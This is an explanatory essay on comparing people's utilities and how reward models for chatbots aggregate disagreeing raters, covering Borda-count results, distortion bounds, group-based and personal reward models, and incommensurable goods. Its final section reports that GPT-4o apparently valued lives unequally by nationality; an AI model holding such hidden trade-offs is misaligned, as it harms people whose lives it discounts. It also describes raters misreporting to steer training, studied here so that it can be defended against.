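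Some training data might come from people who have changed. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that someone who says they enjoy the piano more now than as a teenager is comparing two rather different minds. Someone deciding whether to start therapy likewise compares their possible future selves. He argues that if people can make these comparisons, they can plausibly make at least some comparisons with others. But unlike Ann and Ben, a person's former and present selves share memories.

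Brain scans can predict some of the difference in how much pain people report from the same stimulus. In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging-Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) scanned people while a laser delivered brief pulses of heat to one hand. The pulses had the same energy for everyone, but people's average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. A model trained on 199 people's brain scans predicted the ratings of 200 others with an R² of 0.24, and adding questionnaires and other pain tests raised this to 0.36. The model also predicted ratings of pressure and contact heat in American and South Korean volunteers, though less accurately.

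But the labels were still ratings. Zhang and colleagues note that some people give high numbers for any sensation, whether pain, touch, sound or light. A brain pattern that predicts this habit would improve R² without measuring pain.

In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with EEG. They gave 161 people in Munich 80 laser pulses each, repeated the experiment about a month later, and then tested their models on data from 111 people in a Beijing study.

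| Share of variation in pain ratings explained (R²) | Fitted in Munich | Munich model tested in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | 0.14 to 0.17 | about 0 |
| One person's changes from moment to moment | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

The between-person pattern held up when the same Munich volunteers came back, so it was probably more than chance. It failed only with new people, the Beijing volunteers, who were younger, received fewer pulses, and used a different scale, on which a rating of 4 out of 10 marked the point where a sensation became painful. Any of these differences could explain the failure. Even so, the EEG models that worked in both cities can detect when Ann is hurting more than usual, but not whether she is hurting more than Ben, which a common unit requires.

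### Hausman's objection

Daniel Hausman's argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) implies that none of this data bears on utility as satisfied preference. On that view, comparing Ann with Ben means comparing how fully the world matches what each of them wants. Science can discover how upbringing and circumstances produce preferences, and a model could learn those patterns well. But Hausman argues that the comparison requires a different kind of law, which connects each person's preferences and the state of the world to a common measure, and that no evidence could support such a law. Brain scans supply a measure only if utility means feeling. If a father wants his estranged daughter to succeed and never hears that she has, his preference is satisfied, but a scanner can't detect that.

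Hausman allows one exception. If a person's preferences have a top and a bottom, and cardinal numbers represent them, he holds that equal range is the only correct rule. His reason is that neither Ann nor Ben has any preference satisfied at the bottom of their ranking, so neither can be better satisfied than the other there. He does not appeal to fairness. His range covers everything a person can conceive of, which is far more than four options or a set of chatbot answers. *Statistical normalization methods* replies that other rules clearly exist. This does not quite answer Hausman, because he argues that the other rules bring in something besides the satisfaction of preferences.

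However, the equal-range assumption has strange results. Someone who can imagine greater bliss than their neighbour counts as worse off in the same circumstances, because their life falls further short of the best one they can imagine. Hausman concludes that wellbeing cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences. If he is right, a reward model could at most estimate where an outcome falls between a person's best and worst, and the unit for comparing people would come from a philosophical argument that no training data could confirm.

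### Do people learn how strongly to feel?

A common human nature might supply the unit for felt pleasure, or for a broader sense of how much people value things. Human livers work in much the same way because people have common ancestors and faced the same selection pressures, and perhaps the same is true of human wanting. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, considers this inference hasty. Sugar maple leaves are mostly about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 inches and some are 6, so members of one species can differ by a factor of two. In the example of Ann and Ben, a difference of a factor of 1.05 is enough to change the answer.

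Schulz's main point is that people may learn from their culture how intensely to want things. A child who grows up on Stoic teaching may come to value everything more evenly than a child who grows up on the story of Jacob, who tore his clothes in grief and refused comfort. To show how such habits could spread, Schulz simulated societies that each began with ten families, each with its own farming method and utility scale. The family with the best farming method wrote the society's founding myth, which taught both the method and the family's scale. Later generations copied the myth because the farming advice worked, and picked up the scale along with it. One society ended up with scales between 70 and 80 (out of 100) and another with scales between 25 and 35.

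The simulation assumes that people learn utility scales from myths, so it cannot be evidence that they do. But it shows how people within a culture could become comparable while cultures drift apart. It also suggests looking for a conversion between cultures' scales in their writing, myths and art, which Schulz recommends studying as well as brains. Language models train on a great deal of this material, so they may be better placed than any earlier method to find a conversion. But as Schulz concedes, a culture may teach people how to express intensity without changing how intensely they value things. A model trained on Stoic letters and biblical laments can learn that the Stoics wrote more calmly, but the texts alone don't show whether they valued things less intensely.

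### When a rough comparison is enough

Many decisions don't need an exact exchange rate between people's utilities. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan's family is suffering in a concentration camp. We can tell that Juan is worse off without a theory of units. Sen made the same point by asking whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. He proposed leaving the exchange rate open within a range and accepting a ranking only if it holds for every rate in that range.

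If one of Ann's points is worth somewhere between half and twice one of Ben's, X and Y are both better than Z, but we can't tell which of X and Y is better. A model trained on people's comparisons could narrow such ranges, but only where those comparisons agree. It would also learn any prejudice those people share, such as taking some people's pain less seriously.

A rough range for the exchange rate between Tom's units and Asha's may be enough for the council to decide. On its original figures, closing the street has a net value of 5 − 1.7k in Asha's units, where k is the value of one of Tom's units in Asha's. The closure does more good than harm if k is below about 2.9. If the evidence put k between 0.5 and 2, the council could close the street without a more precise estimate, but a range from 1 to 4 would leave the decision open.

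## What does a reward model do when people disagree?

Developers usually pool many people's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them, without including who made each comparison in the data. They seldom estimate Ann's and Ben's utilities separately and then combine them. When Ann and Ben disagree, how the model is trained determines whose preference prevails.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. They prove that with hidden context, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning:

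Borda(a) = average over all options b of P(a over b)

where P(a over b) is the chance that a randomly chosen person picks a over b.

The proof starts from the effect of raising one option's score, which lowers the loss on comparisons the option won and raises it on comparisons it lost. At the best fit these effects balance, so the option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with all pairs equally common and each option free to take any score.

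*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the 15 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model scores red highest, although three of the five people like blue best.

That may be a good result. If the three blue supporters like red almost as much and the other two hate blue, red has the higher total utility. But Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. It gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it, so someone who finds their second choice nearly perfect and someone who finds it dreadful both give it one point. In effect, Borda count puts everyone's preferences on a common scale whose unit is one place in the ranking.

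The result also depends on which options people compare. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. Adding green, which nobody prefers to red, makes red the winner. This matters for chatbots because a model generates the answers that people compare, and it may phrase the same answer in many ways. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that such near-copies can change the scores of other answers. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which requires a definition of resemblance.

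### The students who need aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Share of users | Utility of other advice (X) | Utility of grant information (Y) |
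|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower-income students | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.48 | 0.60 |

If everyone picks the option they prefer, X wins 80 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores X higher, and training makes the chatbot talk less about grants. Least-squares regression on numerical utilities would instead recover the averages, 0.48 for X and 0.60 for Y, and score Y higher. But the company would then need ratings that mean the same thing for every student.

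More comparisons would not help. Suppose the lower-income students had valued X at 0.5 and Y at 0.6. The average would then be 0.58 for X and 0.52 for Y, so X would be better, yet every student would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can rank options by average utility for every population. Standard training does get the order right if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That condition fails here because grant information matters a great deal to a few people.

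### Why noisy choices help

The results change if people sometimes choose the option they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The table shows them without noise and at two levels of choice consistency (β).

| | Higher-income students who pick X | Lower-income students who pick X | All students who pick X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| β = 10 | 73% | about 0% | 58% |
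| β = 1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |

At β = 1, Y wins 53 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks Y above X. The higher-income students hardly care, so they choose almost at random and their votes nearly cancel out. The lower-income students have ten times as much at stake and choose much more consistently. When β times the utility gap is small, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so the chance that a student picks X is about 1/2 + (β/4) × (u_X − u_Y). Averaged over all students, this is 1/2 plus β/4 times the average utility gap.

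At β = 10, the curve is flat for the lower-income students because they already pick Y almost every time. Even if the grant were worth more to them, their share of the vote could not grow. The result switches from Y to X as β rises past about 5, so raters who choose more carefully can make the pooled data a worse guide to total utility.

Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a 53 per cent majority counts the same as a 99 per cent one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that this replaces Borda count with another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

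### How much utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers

taking the worst case over all possible populations. For the students, a method that picks X has a ratio of 0.60/0.48, or 1.25. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

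(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data. This is close to β/2 when β is large. If each person supplies more comparisons, the bound still covers every method that rarely picks an option which loses to all the others, including the standard one.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. For example, with β = 10 and a long list of options, about 4.8 per cent of people might value one special option at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special option and the majority leans slightly the other way, so each pair splits 50–50. The special option has an average utility of 0.048 and the others 0.0095, a ratio of 5. The data look the same whichever option is special, so no method can identify it better than chance.

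One method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the bound exactly. It chooses a mix of answers, with a probability for each instead of a score, such that no other mix would win more than half the time when a random person compares an answer drawn from each mix. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. In the colour example, it always answers blue. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, it gives each answer a third of the time.

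The guarantee follows from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is 1/4. Its average slope out to the largest possible gap is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is about 0.05 at β = 10. Since the Nash mix at least ties with the best mix, its average utility is at least 0.05/0.25 = 1/5 of the best mix's. For standard training, the same argument uses this step twice, so the guarantee is the square of the Nash bound. Gölz and colleagues found populations where standard training's distortion is at least about β.

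If someone choosing between options worth 0 and 1 picks the worse one only 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the Nash guarantee is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues consider this quite reasonable for a worst case. But Nash learning doesn't solve the students' problem. With two options it follows the majority of votes, so at β = 10 it also picks X.

Standard training can do far worse when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, as they normally do. The following example is like those Gölz and colleagues use, and its numbers are for β = 10.

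| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 9,998 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 2 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 30,000 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of the two enthusiasts (about 2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2 for A), so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting model almost never gives answer C, and training can't change it much, the choice is effectively between A and B. Training picks B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, over A, which has an average utility of 0.1. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares A and B directly, and A wins 73 per cent of the time.

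The example needs a huge mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They analyse standard training with capped scores. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives it. Without a mismatch, standard training does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so this refines the earlier result more than it disputes it. A developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own answers faces little risk of exponential loss, but one who reuses comparisons of another model's answers may face more.

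All these ratios require utilities to have a common unit and a meaningful zero, and comparisons provide neither. Adding 1 to every utility in the student example changes nobody's choices and leaves Y ahead by 0.12, but lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.08.

### Reasons to misreport

Under Borda count, people can gain by giving false answers. In the colour example, two of the three blue supporters could pretend to prefer green to red. Red's wins would fall from 7 to 5, and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that anyone who wants to influence a chatbot has the same incentive.

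*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that dishonest raters can manipulate newer methods too, including one that maximises average utility and one that favours the worst-off. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can bring the average utility of the first method's result close to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

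Completely removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce average utility. A classic theorem about voting implies that a rule which never rewards lying must either always follow one particular person or only choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues deduce that, with k raters, any such training method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best average utility. As a compromise, they estimate how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer and use the median weight for each feature. If a rater already wants more formality than the median, exaggerating that preference won't move the median. This method removes most of the incentive to lie, provided that a chatbot can vary each feature independently. But a median can differ from an average, and among the students the median preference is slightly for X.

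### Five rules, applied to the students

Most proposed remedies replace Borda count with a deliberately chosen rule. Even if choices contained no noise and the developer knew everything each rule needs, the rules would select different things to show the students, and some of their selections would change if lower-income students were much rarer.

| Rule | 20% of users have low incomes | 0.1% of users have low incomes |
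|---|---|---|
| Borda count or Nash learning | X | X |
| Highest average utility | Y | X |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | Y | Y |
| Highest utility at the bottom 1% of users | Y | X |
| Separate answers for each group | Y for low incomes, X for others | Y for low incomes, X for others |

The bottom-1-per-cent rule comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. Their simplest version gives answer a a mean μ and a spread s, and sets the chance that a beats b to

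Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A wide spread warns the developer that people may disagree about an answer.

They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. Differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden disagreement. On prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom 1 per cent of their score distributions cut this to 13 per cent with the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per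 cent.

This remedy assumes that pooled comparisons reveal the spread, but they do so only indirectly. If the students' two options are the only ones compared, the option that wins more often gets the higher mean, so X still ranks higher. Ranking by the bottom 1 per cent is also a strong moral position, since it gives any group larger than 1 per cent something close to a veto.

### Protecting the worst-off group

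Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method. It fits a separate reward model to each group of raters, then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest of the groups' scores. This requires enough data from each group, and the groups must be known in advance or inferred from the data.

The second condition often fails for the people the method is meant to protect. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority got results comparable to the majority's only once it made up about 20 per cent of the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning the features of a good answer from everyone, and the weights on those features separately for each group. This raised win rates by up to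 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF in the paper's tests, but it assumes that the groups have much in common.

A deeper problem is that finding the worst-off group requires comparing levels of utility between groups, and preference comparisons don't provide the common zero or the common unit needed to do that.

### Separate models for separate people

If the chatbot can tell who is asking, it may not have to settle the disagreement. Showing grant information only to the lower-income students gives an average utility of 0.68, which is higher than showing either option to everyone would give.

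*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) compares one reward model with separate models for groups that have different preferences. Separate models raised overall agreement with people's judgments from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Agreement rose by 7.3 points for the majority and by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the two minorities, which seems to have left the majority as the worst-served group.

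A group-based method can also give guarantees for groups that overlap, such as women and lower-income students. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to give every group on a list the best possible worst-case distortion at once. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with other people's ratings. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The chatbot has to know each user's groups, and small groups need more data. Somebody must also list the groups beforehand, and unlisted groups get no guarantee.

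The evidence for fitting a reward model to each individual is mixed. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. It uses two datasets that record who made each choice: PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 from five countries. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted new choices with about 67 per cent accuracy, 3 points better than an existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and keeping only people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. The personal part brought no reliable gain on PRISM either.

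The method can find personal preferences when they exist. In an artificial population with strongly conflicting tastes, one shared model was right 52 per cent of the time and personal models 91 per cent. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. So either people in these datasets disagree less systematically than theorists fear, or the method misses the form their disagreements take. The second is quite possible, because the method uses only the internal features of an existing reward model to represent answers, and that model may have discarded details that people disagree about.

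*P-GenRM* (2026) reports a more encouraging accuracy of 65.2 per cent on PRISM, averaged over groups of users, which is the highest among the methods it compares. That figure combines the benefits of knowing the user and of having a better reward model. Earlier successes also call for caution, because Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracy of LoRe, a well-known method of this kind, and learned from its developers that a bug had affected the figures.

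Even perfect personal models would not help the council. A chatbot can give Asha and Tom different answers, but the street is either open or closed for both of them. The council would have to combine the two models' scores, and for that it would still need a common unit.

### Voting rules and a second question

For shared decisions, developers can choose a voting rule openly. Nash learning is the main candidate, and exact copies of an answer don't affect its result, though near-copies can. Rawat notes that some of these proposals are not yet settled practice. Writing the rule down also does not ensure that training follows it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a case in which every rater prefers one answer to another, yet the reward model ranks the second higher. Borda count would never do this, but a real model can because it calculates all its scores from the same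 limited set of features, so fitting some comparisons better can make others worse.

The same survey describes an easy way to learn more, which is to ask each person two questions instead of one. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. They might all be indifferent, or half might feel strongly each way. One answer per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. But if indifferent people choose at random each time, their two answers to the same question will agree only half the time, while people with strong views will almost always give the same answer twice. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what mix of preferences a population contains. Response times may also reveal how strongly people feel. A developer with this information could maximise either average utility or the product of people's utilities, but the data don't determine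 which to choose. The average is the same whether everyone gets 2 or half get 3 and the other half get 1, while the product is higher when everyone gets 2.

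## Can one learned number compare different kinds of good?

Putting different kinds of good on one scale is a problem even when an action affects only one person, since Asha's +5 for closing the street already depends on how much her sleep counts against her driving time. Developers have to make similar trade-offs whenever they want a chatbot to be both helpful and safe, or a driverless car to be both quick and careful.

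### Weights, limits and mixed data

The usual method is to score each good separately and add up the scores with weights. Suppose a developer has one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both giving marks out of 10. Answer A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and answer B scores 6 and 8. If helpfulness has a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w,

score of A = 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

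score of B = 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

A wins if w is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and B wins if it is below. A weight can be interpreted only alongside the scales it applies to. If the developer marked safety out of 100 and gave A 40 and B 80, A would win only if w were above 0.93.

Another method is to set a minimum for one good and maximise the other. If the developer wants the most helpful answer that scores at least 5 for safety, B wins, and if the minimum is 4, A wins. This method still sets a rate of exchange between the two goods, though an odd one, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for safety below the minimum and extra safety above it counts for nothing. With a minimum of 5, an answer scoring 10 for helpfulness and 4.9 for safety would lose to one scoring 1 and 5.

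A limit can also select an answer that no weight would. Suppose answer C scores 7 for helpfulness and 6 for safety. A beats C whenever w is above 1/2, and B beats C whenever w is below 2/3, so C loses at every weight. But with a lower limit of 5 on safety, C is the best of the three.

The developer can also train a single model on mixed data. Suppose some raters judge helpfulness and others judge safety, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores and a β of 1. The helpfulness raters then pick A 95 per cent of the time and the safety raters 2 per cent. The trained model scores A higher if more than about 52 per cent of the comparisons come from the helpfulness raters. The amount of data collected for each purpose therefore acts as the weight, even if nobody thought of it as one. The threshold is below 57 per cent because the safety raters, like the lower-income students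 asked about grants, already choose almost unanimously.

Some developers train chatbots to follow a list of principles written in plain language, a method called Constitutional AI. This doesn't remove the need for a rate at which to trade one kind of good against another. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that telling a model to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between those principles, and that something else must determine which principle takes priority in a given case.

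### Who sets the weights?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how driverless cars combine different goods into one number. The planning software continually compares possible paths and takes the one with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the centre of the lane and saving energy. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of the research is about finding ranges of weights that keep the car reliable in different conditions. The weights also distribute risk, since a slightly higher weight on progress could mean that the car leaves cyclists a little less room. According to Wang, no one claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute that risk.

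The choice is more explicit in Wang's other case, which concerns how far a donated liver may travel in the United States. Sharing livers more widely helps the sickest patients and reduces differences between regions, but longer journeys can damage the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records to simulate hundreds of possible policies, including one that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They discarded a policy if another was better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The remaining policies form what economists call a Pareto frontier, and the researchers left the choice between them to policymakers.

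Spizzirri objects that a frontier only postpones putting different goods on one scale. Choosing an action still requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human's judgment, and asking a human about every decision is impractical. This problem is serious for a car that chooses a path many times a second, but much less serious for allocating livers, because people need to choose the policy only once.

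### Neither better, worse nor equal

These methods assume that a correct weight exists, or at least that choosing one does no harm. Goodman (2021) denies this in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, using an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose you have tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is how good they taste to you.

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
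2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
3. The pie with cream still does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would taste better than the sorbet, so they are not equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument. Chang concludes that the two desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Numbers cannot represent this relation. If the pie is worth 7 and the sorbet is neither better nor worse, the sorbet must also be worth 7, and then any improvement to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. Completeness, an axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, therefore fails, so no utility function exists. Defining utility as pleasure does not avoid the argument, because the example is already about a single kind of pleasure.

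Chang thinks such options can be compared, and that we don't have to choose between them at random. When our reasons run out, she argues, we can commit ourselves to one option, and the commitment gives us a new reason to choose it. Goodman infers that people have nothing like a reward function for a machine to discover. A system that watches someone's behaviour cannot learn a preference that does not exist until the person commits.

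Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring software. The literature contains more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and a theorem shows that three common requirements cannot, in general, all be met at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But the theorem proves only that the requirements conflict. One of them could still be the best for hiring, and Goodman does not apply the small-improvement test to find out.

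### What the choices leave open

Even if some options are on a par, a model trained on choices could not easily identify them. Wang imagines someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. They may prefer Lisbon, find neither city better and pick arbitrarily, or start without a preference and form one by thinking it over. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Wang calls options that are on a par "incommensurable", and argues that behaviour alone cannot reliably distinguish them from options that are equal or that the person is unsure about.

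A more detailed record would help a little. Suppose people pick pie with cream over plain pie 95 per cent of the time, and split evenly between plain pie and sorbet. The Bradley–Terry model predicts they will also pick pie with cream over sorbet 95 per cent of the time. If they do so only 55 per cent of the time, the model is wrong. Parity would explain why, but so would the simpler idea that people make more mistakes when they compare unlike things, which means a lower β for pies against sorbets than for pies against pies.

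Developers could let people answer that one option is "neither better, worse nor equal" to another. Wang doubts that this would work in a large survey, because respondents would have to distinguish this relation, called parity, from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful philosophical work. A Pareto frontier is no substitute, because it can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each offers something the other lacks, but the choice between them isn't hard.

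### Choosing anyway

The council has to either close the street or leave it open, whether or not parity exists. If the two plans are on a par, neither choice is a mistake, so software that scores one plan 7.0 and the other 6.9 does no harm by picking the first. But it is harmful to treat the gap of 0.1 as a real difference in value, for instance by adding it up over ten thousand residents.

Refusing to rank options can also leave someone worse off. Someone who finds sorbet and pie on a par could swap a pie with cream for a sorbet, and then the sorbet for a plain pie, losing the cream. They can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up, but then they have to keep track of their past choices.

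Parity may also be an illusion caused by vagueness. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, and perhaps there is no exact amount of cream at which the pie becomes better than the sorbet. On one account of vagueness, "better" has many acceptable precise meanings, and the pie is better on some of them and worse on others. On a less popular account, which Wang mentions but does not accept, there is an exact answer but we don't know it. Chang replies to this sort of view that you have tasted both desserts and know everything relevant about them. This reply isn't quite decisive, because people can be unsure of their own tastes.

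If there is an exact answer to how different goods compare, a system can try to learn it as a single number. On the other views, a system can at best learn a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to represent a partial ordering, such as keeping a separate reward for each good or giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single figure. It also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

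Wang proposes using several reward models with slightly different weights and ranking one option above another only if all the models agree. Here are four such models applied to the two chatbot answers.

| Weight on helpfulness | Answer A (9 and 4) | Answer A, slightly improved (9.2 and 4) | Answer B (6 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.60 | 7.00 |
| 0.55 | 6.75 | 6.86 | 6.90 |
| 0.60 | 7.00 | 7.12 | 6.80 |
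| 0.65 | 7.25 | 7.38 | 6.70 |

All four models rank the improved version of A above the original, but they differ on whether A ranks above B, and they still differ after the improvement. Chang's example has the same pattern. With a large improvement, such as raising A's safety score from 4 to 6, every model would rank A above B.

Wang offers this as a concept, has not tested it, and accepts that it would be slower and more expensive than using one model. Somebody also has to choose the range of weights. If it ran from 0.58 to 0.65, all the models would prefer A and the choice would no longer count as hard. Still, a range of weights is easier to defend than a single weight, just as a range of exchange rates between people was easier to defend than a single rate.

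A system can learn where people hesitate only if its training data record hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models choose between two patients who need the same kidney. People often declined to decide when the considerations were closely balanced. The models rarely declined, even when they could choose to flip a coin.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports an exception. When the patients differed only in how much they were to blame, models chose to decide at random in 79 per cent of trials. When the third option was labelled as declining to choose, they still took it in 59 per cent. This isn't clear evidence that the models recognise parity, because if blame should not count, the two patients are equal and a coin toss is the obvious answer.

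### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that preferences are a poor substitute for values. They call the usual approach "preferentist" because it represents people's values as preferences and judges an AI system by how well it satisfies those preferences. Of the 94 papers on AI alignment that Smart and colleagues read, 90 per cent treated values as measurable and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation.

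A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason. Suppose Tom and his neighbour Ruth both want the council to leave a nearby street open. Tom worries that closing it would send traffic past his house, while Ruth believes public roads should be open to everyone. A model trained on their choices would treat their preferences as the same. If the council then offered to put a barrier on Tom's street too, Tom might change his mind, while Ruth would object even more.

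Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, such as safety or freedom. They then combine these judgments as far as they can, which may leave some options unranked, and then decide. The first step is harder than measuring a few features of each option. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the person being helped was trying to do. Language models may already have learned rough versions of such concepts from text, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building into more structured models of human thinking.

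A model like this would probably predict Ruth's reaction better, but it would not supply the missing rate between sleep and driving time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't expect it to. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For broader systems, they propose standards that the people affected have agreed on and that fit the system's role, such as those of a good assistant. Wang replies that the standards for a role can also conflict and produce the same hard choices.

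Someone who defines utility as satisfied preference can accept much of this criticism, because they claim only that getting what we prefer is good for us, not that preferences contain all our values. A more serious problem is that people may form preferences while answering questions about them. Goodman cites decades of experiments in which people rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them or put a price on each. If people do form preferences this way, a reward model trained on choices and one trained on prices could rank the options differently even with perfect data, and it would be unclear which one measured the person's utility.

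### Exchange rates between lives

Language models can also contain trade-offs that no developer set. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders to allow for any tendency to pick the first option. They then gave every outcome a mean utility and a spread, using the same bell-curve formula as the method for detecting disagreement between raters.

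"Utility Engineering" tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes. Larger models gave more coherent answers, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. As models grew, the utility they assigned to a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Different models' preferences also became more alike, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training text.

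To compare lives, they varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give the same utility. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked above lives in the United States. Years of life saved cannot explain this order, since people in Pakistan live shorter lives on average than people in the other two countries.

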